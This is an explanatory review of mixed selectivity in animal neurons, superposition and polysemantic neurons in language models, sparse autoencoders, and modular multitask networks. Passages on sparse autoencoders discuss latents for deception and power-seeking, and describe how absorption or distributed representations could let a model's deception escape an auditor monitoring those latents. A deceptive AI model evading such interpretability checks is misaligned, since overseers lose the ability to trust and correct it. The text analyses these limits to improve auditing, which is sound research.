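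The three neurons can support any other yes-or-no task on the same four cases. If *f*(*S*, *C*) is the desired output, written as 1 or 0, the readout can compute

*f*(0,0) + [*f*(1,0) − *f*(0,0)]*S* + [*f*(0,1) − *f*(0,0)]*C* + [*f*(1,1) − *f*(1,0) − *f*(0,1) + *f*(0,0)]*P*,

which equals *f* in every case. There are 16 such tasks. A linear readout of *S* and *C* alone can perform 14 of them, all except XOR and its reverse.

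The gap is small here because there are only four cases. As Tye and colleagues explain, the number of classifications that need high dimensionality grows exponentially with the number of cases, and these classifications become the majority. Fusi and colleagues compare the maximum number of dimensions with and without nonlinear mixing. For two variables with *k* values each, the maximum is *k*² with nonlinear mixing and 2*k* − 1 with pure neurons, counting the threshold as one dimension. If *k* is 10, these are 100 and 19. Reaching *k*² also requires diverse neurons, because a thousand copies of *P* would add no more dimensions than one.

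This flexibility could make new tasks quick to learn. The animal only has to adjust the weights of a readout and can leave the neurons that feed it unchanged. A simple rule that corrects the weights after each error is enough. Tye and colleagues trace the idea to Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early learning network described in 1962, which had a layer of units with random connections to the inputs. Those units had mixed selectivity and let a simple readout separate the inputs.

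Fusi and colleagues also argue that the prefrontal cortex has too few neurons to dedicate each one to a single task. Training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons, so if each neuron could serve only one task, the monkey would run out of neurons after two or three tasks. This is a good reason to think that tasks share neurons, but not that those neurons must mix variables nonlinearly, since neurons that mix them linearly could also serve several tasks.

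### Reliability with noisy neurons

Neurons respond a little differently each time an animal meets the same situation, so a readout may mistake one situation for another. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, calculated how mixing affects the number of such mistakes. Their stimuli have *K* features, each with *n* possible values. In a code of order *O*, each neuron responds to one combination of values of *O* features. Order 1 is pure selectivity, and higher orders mix more features.

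In the mouse's task, an order 1 code has four neurons, one for each fruit and one for each smell, and two are active at a time. An order 2 code also has four neurons, one for each combination, but only one is active at a time. In both codes, changing the fruit silences one neuron and activates another, so the distance between the two activity patterns is the same. But the order 2 code uses half the energy, which Johnston and colleagues measure as the sum of the squared firing rates. If its neurons fire √2 (about 1.4) times as fast, the two codes use equal energy, and the order 2 patterns are farther apart by the same factor. A mistake happens when noise pushes a pattern more than halfway towards another. Large disturbances are much rarer than small ones, so a modest increase in distance can prevent many mistakes.

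In general, the squared distance between the two most similar patterns, divided by the energy, is 2*O*/*K*, which always increases with mixing. The main result is that, in many cases, mixed codes make orders of magnitude fewer decoding errors than pure codes that use the same number of spikes.

The improvement requires more neurons. A code of order *O* has one neuron for each combination of values within each set of *O* features. For six features with ten values each, the formulas give the following figures.

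| Order of the code | Neurons needed | Squared distance per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure) | 60 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 1 |
| 6 (fully mixed) | 1,000,000 | 2 |

Johnston and colleagues count the metabolic energy needed to maintain neurons separately from the energy used to fire spikes, so a code that uses few spikes can still use a lot of energy overall. Mixing also changes the kind of errors that occur. In a fully mixed code, all patterns are equally far apart, so a wrong answer may differ from the right one in all six features, whereas the nearest patterns in a pure code differ in only one. An animal might do better with less mixing if small errors are harmless to it.

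Mixing may protect a signal from later noise without protecting the mixing step from noisy inputs. This could explain why a model of the prefrontal cortex seems to contradict the claim of reliability. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a simulated network that received increasing noise with its inputs. The more complex a type of selectivity was, the faster units lost it, and the network's performance fell along with its mixed selectivity. Johnston and colleagues added noise after the neurons had mixed the variables.

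Mixing can also make the original variables harder to recover. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2015 model by Orhan and Ma in which neurons average their responses to two stimuli and a decoder estimates each stimulus separately. Mixing made these estimates less accurate. In numerical comparisons, it reduced accuracy more than halving the strength of the neurons' responses or doubling their variability relative to the mean did.

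A simplified version with two neurons shows why. Suppose one neuron's rate is 0.6*S* + 0.4*C* and the other's is 0.4*S* + 0.6*C*, each with independent noise of the same size. The decoder can recover *S* by taking three times the first rate minus twice the second. This cancels *C* but multiplies the noise variance by 3² + 2², or 13. A pure neuron for *S* would give *S* without amplifying the noise.

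This model does not refute Johnston and colleagues, because it concerns averaging, whereas they consider neurons that respond to specific combinations. The two also differ in what a decoder must recover. Orhan and Ma suggest that mixing may suit tasks that require some function of the stimuli rather than the stimuli themselves. Kira and colleagues found this pattern in simulations that matched mixed and pure populations for size and noise. The simulations used the task they had given their mice, in which the correct turn depended on the XOR of two cues. The mixed population encoded the XOR more accurately and conveyed more information about it per spike, but it was less informative about either cue alone.

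### Generalising to new cases

Mixing makes it easier to tell cases apart, but it can hide what they have in common. Suppose a readout learns to report which fruit the mouse has found, but all its training is on days when the breath smelled of banana. If its input is a pure neuron for *S*, it will also be right when the breath smells of strawberry. If its input is instead four fully mixed neurons, each of which fires in only one of the four cases, training adjusts only the weights of the two that fire with banana breath. The two that fire with strawberry breath still have untrained weights, so the readout does no better than chance on those days.

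The network of *S*, *C* and *P* would not have this problem. *P* is silent throughout training, so the readout learns to rely on *S*, which works just as well with the new smell. Mixing harms generalisation much less when it adds to the simpler responses than when it replaces them.

Extra dimensions can also make a readout less accurate when it is trained on few examples, because they give it more ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. Fusi and colleagues imagine one neuron for each ear and a readout trained to identify which side is louder. A boundary based on six noisy examples may be badly tilted. If the circuit first reduces the two firing rates to their difference, the same six examples can be enough to place the boundary well. Fusi and colleagues conclude that the brain needs to discard irrelevant variables and then expand the remaining ones into a high-dimensional form.

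The balance may depend on what proportion of neurons respond to each stimulus. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi argued in 2013 that this proportion controls the trade-off between generalisation and discrimination in populations of mixed neurons. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* describes an example in flies, which learn odours using about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. If each odour activated just one cell, the fly could store at most 2,000 odours, and it would miss an odour whenever the corresponding cell failed to fire. It would also have trouble recognising that two mixtures are similar. Instead, each odour activates a small set of cells, which keeps most odours distinct but allows some overlap.

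Animals may also move along this trade-off as they learn. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded 376 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys that were learning an XOR rule from scratch. On each trial, a monkey saw a colour, blue or green, and then a shape, a square or a diamond. Only blue with a square and green with a diamond led to a reward. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still, but as they learned, they increasingly looked away early on trials that would bring no reward.

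At first, a decoder could read the colour, the shape and their XOR from the neurons, and the neurons' selectivity was consistent with random mixing. By the last of four learning stages, colour and shape had become harder to decode, but the XOR had not. The neurons' selectivity had moved towards a model in which each neuron is selective only for the XOR. In the researchers' simulations, a decoder trained on some conditions and tested on others performed at chance with random mixing, but it generalised the XOR as well as possible when the neurons were selective only for the XOR.

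Decoders trained on the monkeys' neural activity also generalised the XOR better after learning, but this could reflect the expectation of a reward. The researchers therefore introduced a second pair of colours, pink and khaki, that followed the same rule, and analysed activity before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet predict the outcome. After learning, a decoder trained to tell the two old colours apart could also tell which new colour played which role. The monkeys also learned the rule faster with the new colours than with the original ones.

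The researchers moved the electrodes between sessions, sampling new neurons each time, so the results show a change in the population and not in any particular neuron. The results also differ from those of Rigotti and colleagues, who found that high dimensionality accompanied correct performance in trained monkeys. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference. Their monkeys saw one complete task from the first day, whereas other experiments often teach a task in parts or alternate between blocks in which different information matters. Switching between several conflicting tasks may favour high dimensionality even after long practice.

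The stage of learning could matter a great deal to a researcher who screens neurons. A neuron that carried the XOR of *S* and *C* would have nonlinear mixed selectivity for those variables. It would also correlate perfectly with the mouse's warning, so the researcher would find it immediately.

### Crosstalk, energy and the number of neurons

When several readouts share a neuron, activity that serves one can disturb another. Engineers call this crosstalk. Suppose *P* also fires whenever there is a loud noise. During the noise, the mouse's readout computes *S* + *C* − 2, which is never above 1/2, so it misses every mismatch. Circuits in which each neuron carries a single signal avoid this problem, and Tye and colleagues credit them with the highest signal-to-noise ratio.

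Tye and colleagues point out that a pure population can also use less energy than a linear mixed population with the same geometry, because firing rates cannot be negative. The two populations are equally useful to a linear readout. This comparison doesn't cover nonlinear mixing, which Johnston and colleagues found separates patterns further for the same energy.

The most serious drawback may be the number of neurons required. *V* variables that each take two values have 2^*V* possible combinations of values, and a population that mixes the variables in every possible way needs about that many neurons. The number stays small in most laboratory tasks, which usually have only a few variables, but 20 variables would require about a million neurons.

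An animal rarely needs every combination of variables. If 10 of the 20 variables matter for one task and the other 10 for a second, the animal never has to mix variables from different tasks, so it needs 2^10 neurons for each task, or 2,048 in total. In general, splitting *V* variables evenly between two separate tasks requires a total of 2^(*V*/2+1) neurons.

To make this saving, the brain has to control which variables reach which mixed neurons. Tye and colleagues call this gating and describe three ways to do it. The simplest is to wire the network so that only the right variables meet, though these connections can be hard to learn. The other two work moment by moment. Rhythmic electrical activity can make one group of input neurons more likely to fire together with the neurons they feed, while another group stays quiet. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that adjust how readily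 neurons respond, can favour neurons with the right receptors. In a small network with four inputs, a context signal that admits two inputs at a time lets the same three mixing units compute the XOR of either pair.

There is evidence that neuromodulators can be this selective. Tye and colleagues cite experiments in which raising dopamine in the prefrontal cortex amplified signals about unpleasant events, such as foot shocks, but not about sugar rewards, in neurons that project to one region of the brainstem. Raising dopamine suppressed activity in neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens, a deeper structure involved in reward. These experiments show that a chemical signal can change which information a group of neurons transmits, but not that the brain uses gating to limit the number of mixed neurons it needs.

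Gating would also complicate a search for important neurons. If a researcher ablated *P* while a gate was blocking its inputs, nothing would change, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the mouse's warning does not depend on *P*.

### Where pure selectivity persists

If mixing has these costs, pure neurons should remain where a circuit needs speed and fidelity more than flexibility. Tye and colleagues place them mainly where sensory signals enter the brain and where motor commands leave it. A bipolar cell in the retina, for example, must faithfully pass on the signal from light-sensitive cells.

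They describe parts of the amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotional learning, as an intermediate case. Some of its neurons respond to good outcomes and others to bad ones, largely regardless of context. A cue that predicts a foot shock activates about 10 to 15% of neurons there, and the background firing rate is roughly one spike per second. In the prefrontal cortex, such a cue activates 30 to 40% of neurons, but the background rate is about ten spikes per second, so each neuron's signal is less distinct.

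These boundaries are not sharp. Johnston and colleagues report that even neurons in primary sensory and motor areas almost always mix features nonlinearly to some degree. The amygdala also contains mixed neurons, and *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* links linear mixed neurons in part of the amygdala to the ability to generalise across social situations.

The usefulness of mixing may depend as much on how a network learns as on where its neurons are. Tye and colleagues argue that diverse mixing is most useful when a population has little information about the tasks it must support. But in a network trained by backpropagation, as modern artificial networks are, each unit receives a detailed error signal that indicates how to change its weights. Such a network still needs some nonlinear mixing to solve a problem like XOR, but it may need only a few specific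 mixed neurons, like *P*, rather than a large and varied population of them.

Wójcik and colleagues found something close to this in simulation. They used backpropagation to train simple networks on the monkeys' XOR task, with a penalty for high activity, and the networks converged on units selective only for the XOR. But these networks learned only one task, and their training didn't reward them for keeping colour or shape available for another.

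## Why components of language models respond to unrelated things

Unlike the networks trained on the monkeys' task, a language model cannot specialise in one rule. It uses the same neurons for recipes, contracts and computer code, and many of them respond to things with no obvious connection. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron in GPT-2 Medium, an early language model, that reacts strongly to commas in lists, to adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and to some prepositions. Another neuron, in an image classifier, seems to respond to both dog noses and metal poles. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, but there are others. An auditor's chance of separating a neuron's functions depends on which explanation is right.

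### Overlapping directions

Suppose a layer has *m* dimensions and represents *d* features, where *d* is larger than *m*. Each feature *i* has a value *f*ᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a direction *w*ᵢ. The layer's activation is the sum

*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*_d*w*_d,

or *h* = *Wf* for short, where the columns of *W* are the directions. A later component can read feature *i* by taking the dot product of *h* with *w*ᵢ. If the directions have unit length, it gets

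*w*ᵢ·*h* = *f*ᵢ + the sum of *f*ⱼ(*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ) over all the other features *j*.

The added sum is interference. It would always be zero if the directions were orthogonal, but only *m* orthogonal directions fit into *m* dimensions.

The overlaps can still be small. Shi and colleagues show that the squared overlaps of *d* unit directions in *m* dimensions add up to at least *d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the typical overlap is therefore at least 0.03. One other active feature with a value of 1 would then shift the reading by about 0.03, but 100 of them with random signs would typically shift it by about 0.3. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

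Nonlinear functions also help a network distinguish between things that activate the same neuron. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so a neuron with a negative offset outputs zero when its input is weak. Black and colleagues imagine one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both are active, a later neuron for cars receives enough input to fire, while neurons for the other objects stay below their thresholds.

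### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and the two have opposite directions, so *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂.

A linear readout predicts *f*₁ as a multiple of *h* plus a constant. The largest share of the variance in *f*₁ it can explain is the squared correlation between *f*₁ and *h*. Each feature has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and *h* has twice that, so the squared correlation is 1/2 for any *p*.

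A ReLU readout takes the positive part of *h* as *f*₁ and the positive part of −*h* as *f*₂. It is wrong only when both features are active, because they then cancel and *h* is 0. This happens with probability *p*², so the share of variance explained is

1 − *p*²/[*p*(1 − *p*)] = 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*).

| Chance that each feature is active | Best linear readout | ReLU readout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 0% |
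| 1 in 10 | 50% | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |

When features are rarely active, a model can store two of them almost perfectly in one dimension by giving them opposite directions, yet a linear probe would recover only half the variance of each. So a mediocre probe score does not show that a model represents a feature poorly. Elhage and colleagues introduced this kind of toy model in 2022 and found that small networks learn such opposite pairs in training, as well as sets of directions that form triangles and pentagons.

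### Storing features and computing new ones

The number of dimensions a layer needs depends on how later components read it. Suppose at most *k* of the *d* features are active at once. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues that, for a single linear readout to recover every such combination to within a fixed error, the number of dimensions must grow nearly as *k*² but only logarithmically with *d*. Candès and colleagues showed in 2006 that a sparse optimisation, which searches for a small set of active features that would produce *h*, needs only about *k* log(*d*/*k*) dimensions if the features' directions are suitable.

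If 100 out of a million features are active, *k*² log *d* is about 138,000 and *k* log(*d*/*k*) is about 920. These formulas omit constant factors, so only the contrast between them is meaningful. A transformer's next layer takes weighted sums and applies a nonlinear function, so neither result describes it exactly.

Computing new features takes a wider network than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024) studied networks that compute the AND of many pairs of yes-or-no features, as the neuron *P* did for fruit and smell. Storing *n* answers takes a number of dimensions proportional to log *n* if only a fixed number are true at once, but computing them takes a width of at least about √(*n* log *n*).

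The bound comes from counting the bits that the weights must hold. If one network design must be able to produce the *n* answers in any order, its weights must specify which of the *n*! orderings to produce, which takes about *n* log *n* bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of width *m* has about *m*² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, *m*² must be at least about *n* log *n*. For a million ANDs, this gives roughly 4,500 neurons, again ignoring constants. The bound applies to a design that can handle the whole family of tasks, so one particular function may need fewer neurons.

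When a layer computes far more results than it has neurons, each neuron has to contribute to many of them. Hänni and colleagues (2024) showed how this could work with a layer in which each neuron connects to a random subset of the inputs and fires when at least two of them are active. A readout detects whether a particular pair is active by averaging the neurons connected to both inputs. Ablating one neuron would slightly weaken many results and probably eliminate none. The same researchers showed that some random, untrained layers make the AND of every pair of inputs readable. A probe that detects the combination of, say, a medical question and a harmful request therefore doesn't show that training built a component for that combination or that the model uses it.

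The choice of training loss can affect whether neurons serve several functions each. In a 2026 experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network to compute a set of simple functions, too many for its 50 neurons to handle separately. When training minimised the squared error, the network computed only half of the functions. With higher powers of the error, which penalise large mistakes more heavily, it spread its errors evenly. With the fourth power, each function used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions.

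### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to several features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. These directions are orthogonal, so the features don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features. Rotating the axes by 45° would align each axis with one feature, so the neurons are polysemantic only because of the choice of axes.

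Chance can also make a neuron respond to unrelated features. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) studied networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights sometimes put two features on the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity then kept them there.

A third cause is composition. If a model represents concepts as combinations of shared parts, a neuron for one part will respond to every concept that contains it. For example, a neuron that responds to "scissors", "trousers" and "binoculars" may detect nouns that are grammatically plural but name a single object. An observer who considers only the objects would call it polysemantic.

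Observers also find patterns where there may be none. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to look for patterns in sets of sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron. People found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 82% of the sets for random directions in the model's activation space and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A list of what activates a neuron is therefore weak evidence about why it responds to those things. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

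### Sharing space and combining variables

Black and colleagues state in a footnote that mixed selectivity is neuroscience's name for polysemanticity. Equating the terms is reasonable as a description, since both refer to neurons that respond to several things. But superposition and nonlinear mixing are different explanations of why neurons do this, and they lead to different expectations.

In superposition, unrelated features share a neuron because the network represents more features than it has dimensions. These features are rarely active together, and when they are, they cause interference that the network has to suppress. In the monkey and mouse experiments, by contrast, every task variable had a value on every trial, and the response to the combination was often the useful part, as with *P*. Unlike superposition, nonlinear mixing can also make activity fill more dimensions than there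 are variables.

The equation *h* = *Wf* makes the difference more exact by treating each neuron's activation as a weighted sum of feature values, which is linear mixed selectivity by the definition used for the monkeys' neurons. A task like XOR still requires some later neuron to combine the features nonlinearly, and the AND constructions show that a network can do this while its features are in superposition. Both kinds of sharing can therefore occur in one model, and even in one neuron.

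The practical warnings from neuroscience also apply to language models. Ranking neurons one at a time can miss information encoded across a group of neurons, and the labels researchers give neurons depend on the conditions tested.

The claimed benefits and drawbacks of mixing don't carry over so easily to language models. The finding that monkeys' neural activity had more dimensions on correct trials gives no reason to think that a more polysemantic language model performs better. Johnston and colleagues' result about reliability under noise concerns neurons that respond to particular combinations of features, not unrelated features that happen to share space. Orhan and Ma's finding that mixing makes the original stimuli harder to recover doesn't transfer either, because they considered linear and unbiased estimators, and a ReLU with a threshold is neither linear nor unbiased.

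Whether an auditor can split a neuron into separate features without losing information depends on why the neuron responds to several things. A better set of directions might separate unrelated features that share the neuron, with nothing lost. But if the neuron computes a combination of features that later layers need, listing those features separately would leave out that computation.

### Sparse autoencoders as a parts list

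Sparse autoencoders are the main attempt to find that better set of directions. In the largest early test, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

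Many latents had a recognisable subject. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, even in pictures, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to deception, power-seeking and flattery, and changing their activity changed the model's output accordingly. Templeton and colleagues caution against reading much into the existence of such latents, because a model can represent lying without itself lying. They also describe their list as incomplete.

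An autoencoder can learn latents that differ from the model's own features. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, imagines a model that represents three colours and three shapes as six features. An autoencoder with enough latents might instead learn nine, one for each coloured shape, partly because training penalises activity. If the activation for a red square is the sum of two orthogonal unit directions, one for red and one for square, two separate latents would each have an activity of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single latent pointing along the sum would need an activity of only √2 (about 1.41) to rebuild the same activation.

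In feature splitting, a larger autoencoder replaces one latent with several narrower ones. This may reveal finer structure in the model, but it can also happen when there is none. Makelov and colleagues (2025) created artificial data with two underlying features. For every penalty up to about 7, a randomly constructed list of 1,000 latents scored better on the training objective than the best list of two. Conversely, Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions that a first had learned from GPT-2. The second explained 55% of the variance in those directions using about four smaller parts for each, so the first autoencoder's latents may not have been basic units.

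Reducing the penalty in the same way can also leave a latent inactive when its feature is present, which researchers call absorption. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues (2025) found a latent that responded to words beginning with S but not to "short". A latent for "short" also represented the first letter, and removing that latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. If absorption affected deception, a general deception latent could stay inactive during one kind of lie. An auditor who monitored only that latent would miss the lie, even if the latent had previously activated only on real deception.

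The list can also vary between training runs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that training the same autoencoder twice on the same data may yield different concepts. But in one comparison cited by Shi and colleagues, 94% of the latents in the first run had a close match in the second. Another study found that the stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for the model's predictions.

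### The unexplained remainder

An autoencoder's latents also don't capture all of each activation. In the Claude experiment, they missed up to 35% of the variance. Adding latents may not eliminate this error. Two-thirds of the 34 million latents in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. For Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to the error as the number of latents grew, and the curve levelled off at about 19% of the variance. That figure extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested, so the error might still fall lower.

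A small share of the variance in a model's representations can have a large effect on its behaviour. In a 2026 study described by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues split a model's representations of concepts into two components, one of which held only 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped this component between two concepts, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials. Swapping the other component had this effect on only 5%. An auditor therefore cannot dismiss what an autoencoder leaves out just because it accounts for little of the variance.

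### Autoencoders with nearly random directions

Nobody has a list of a model's true features, so it is hard to know whether the latents match them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore started with artificial data. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the same number of latents as there were features. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

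They then trained autoencoders on real language models while restricting what these could learn. In the main control, each latent's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The control nearly matched ordinary autoencoders on standard tests:

| Test | Nearly random directions | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
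| Accuracy of descriptions of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading a concept from one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

"Nearly random" needs qualification, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in a direction set by training, and the rest of the autoencoder was trained without this constraint. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the autoencoder could still match a trained one at reading concepts, but the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. The results show that high scores are poor evidence that an autoencoder has found a model's features, though it may still have found some. The researchers present their findings as a criticism of the tests.

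Other work points to the same weakness in the tests. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a list of directions that requires no training because it is read from the weights that turn the residual stream into next-token predictions. In document classification, the list kept 92 to 100% of a trained autoencoder's accuracy above chance. None of its entries represented a subject such as sports, but a classifier could identify the subject by adding up many entries for kinds of token. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used artificial data to build an autoencoder with the correct directions and exact feature values, but one common score ranked it below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders.

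More demanding tests do find a difference between trained autoencoders and random baselines. Makelov and colleagues edited a few latents to try to control how GPT-2 chooses between two names in a sentence, and autoencoders with frozen random directions did much worse than trained ones. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) used models trained on chess moves, where the true position of every piece is known. The best autoencoders scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, compared with 0.01 for autoencoders trained on an untrained model and 0.98 for linear probes, whose targets the researchers had chosen in advance.

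### Whether features are the right parts

Better autoencoders would not help if a model's computation doesn't divide into features. Smith, who worked on autoencoders at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two claims that researchers often conflate. He accepts the weaker claim, that networks represent many features as directions. The stronger claim, which he calls the strong feature hypothesis, is that the whole computation consists of operations on such directions, each understandable on its own. If that were true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely, and an auditor could in principle establish the model's safety by checking every entry.

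Some components of a language model may have no meaning outside the procedure that uses them. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't stand for anything in the program's input or output. A researcher who looked only at the text that activated such a component would struggle to label it.

Smith raises a deeper objection, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't store as a separate item. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer a move because a long search of possible continuations favoured it. The program has a variable for the chosen move, but may have nothing that represents the reasons for choosing it. Similarly, a bacterium behaves as if it aimed to reproduce, without representing that aim internally. Explanations by features also can't rely on further features indefinitely. If a model uses an Arabic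 feature to recognise Arabic, a researcher still has to explain how the model computes that feature.

The main reply is that directions are useful to networks. In the discussion below the essay, one reader argued that when a network decides between two outcomes, there is a direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. If the network also has to combine its concepts freely, it helps for them to have separate directions. Smith agreed that such theoretical arguments exist, but thought the best evidence was the many directions that researchers had found to control behaviour, including one for refusal. Another reader pointed out that a model without such features is hard to distinguish from one whose features people cannot understand.

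Some experiments count against the simplest version of the hypothesis. When Black and colleagues multiplied an image classifier's activations for a picture of a cougar by a constant, which leaves their direction unchanged, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah. A direction's meaning in later layers can therefore depend on how strongly it is active. Engels and colleagues found that some models represent the days of the week around a circle, which requires two dimensions. Neither result rules out a broader definition of a feature, but broadening the definition makes the hypothesis harder to test.

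In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that its title should have said the hypothesis "is wrong", and described autoencoders as useful for exploration but not for finding a model's true variables. Smith has also warned against assuming that every state of interest has its own direction, as refusal does. A model chooses between refusing and complying, so it may well have a variable for that choice, though finding the variable would not reveal the reasons for the choice. Deception might result from many small tendencies, none of which represents an aim to deceive. In that case, an auditor could check a complete and accurate catalogue of a model's features without finding any sign that it deceives people.

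## Training experiments on when networks form separate modules

The parts of a trained language model may each respond to many unrelated things, but a different training process might have produced more specialised parts. Researchers can test this on networks they train themselves, where they control the tasks, the penalties on activity and which weights each example changes. Some have looked for specialisation that arises by itself. Others have forced a skill into a chosen part of a network, then deleted that part to see what other abilities the network lost.

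### Networks trained on many cognitive tasks

Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network of 256 simulated neurons, or units, on 20 tasks, most of them borrowed from animal experiments. Units in a recurrent network feed their activity back to one another, which lets them hold information over a delay. Some tasks required a response in the direction of a stimulus, "anti" tasks required the opposite direction, and others involved comparing or remembering stimuli. A separate input indicated which task to perform.

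After the network was trained on all the tasks together, its units had formed about 15 clusters, each active mainly in a subset of tasks. Yang and colleagues then silenced clusters one at a time. Silencing one of them impaired mainly the anti tasks. In another pair of tasks, the network had to judge one kind of stimulus and ignore a second kind. Silencing the units active in only one of these tasks ruined performance on that task and left the others intact, while silencing the units active in both impaired all the decision-making tasks.

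In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained similar networks on 15 tasks to find out why lesions had such selective effects. The networks had learned reusable operations, which the researchers call dynamical motifs. One motif is a ring of stable activity patterns, with one pattern for each direction. A stimulus moves the network's activity to a point on the ring, where it stays after the stimulus has gone. The networks used the same ring for several tasks that required memory of a direction. For two tasks that required memory of only a category, they used a different motif, with one stable pattern for each category.

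Silencing a cluster that was active during delayed responses harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. In those tasks, the network still processed the stimulus almost normally and failed only when it was time to respond. The clusters therefore specialised in operations rather than whole tasks. Osako and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about the mouse neurons that held first a tone and then an action in memory. The boundaries between clusters depended on an arbitrary threshold, and Driscoll and colleagues silenced two neighbouring clusters together in two of their six example lesions.

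Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, still shared motifs, so the sharing doesn't seem to come from a shortage of dimensions, as it does in superposition. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that the networks shared operations because the tasks had steps in common. If so, giving a language model more neurons would not necessarily lead it to use separate neurons for each behaviour.

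Whether specialisation is visible in individual units depends on the activation function, which converts a unit's input into its output. The clusters lined up with individual units when outputs could only be positive. Driscoll and colleagues found similar clusters when outputs could range from −1 to 1, but these lay along directions that combined many units. Yang and colleagues compared 256 networks with different settings and found that the activation function had the most influence on how many clusters formed. More than 80% of the networks with unit outputs that could grow without limit formed more than five clusters, whereas about 80% of those with unit outputs that levelled off formed only two, the fewest the method could report. Some of the functions that levelled off also never produced negative outputs, so positive outputs alone may not be enough for many clusters to form.

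The order of learning matters too. Yang and colleagues trained some networks on one task after another, using a method that protects connections important for earlier tasks. In these networks, most units active in the two stimulus-selection tasks served both, whereas in networks trained without the protection, many served only one. Recordings from the frontal eye field of monkeys doing similar tasks looked more like the networks with protected connections.

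Driscoll and colleagues also tested how a trained network learns a new task. They trained networks on 14 tasks, froze the existing connections, and then trained only the input that signals the remaining task. The networks learned this task, which was to remember a stimulus and respond in the opposite direction. Training on just two tasks beforehand was enough if one required responding in the opposite direction and the other required memory. Without practice at opposite responses, networks learned much more slowly or failed.

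### Energy costs and the range of variables

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives one mathematical explanation of when neurons specialise. In its model, neurons must encode several variables using as little energy as possible. Firing rates cannot be negative, so each neuron needs an offset large enough to keep its rate at or above zero. Mixing two variables in one neuron saves energy only if it allows a smaller offset.

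Suppose two uncorrelated variables, *s*₁ and *s*₂, each average zero and range from −1 to 1. Two pure neurons could have the rates *s*₁ + *b*₁ and *s*₂ + *b*₂, and a mixed neuron the rate *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *b*. If energy is the average squared firing rate, the costs are

pure: var(*s*₁) + var(*s*₂) + *b*₁² + *b*₂²

mixed: var(*s*₁) + var(*s*₂) + *b*².

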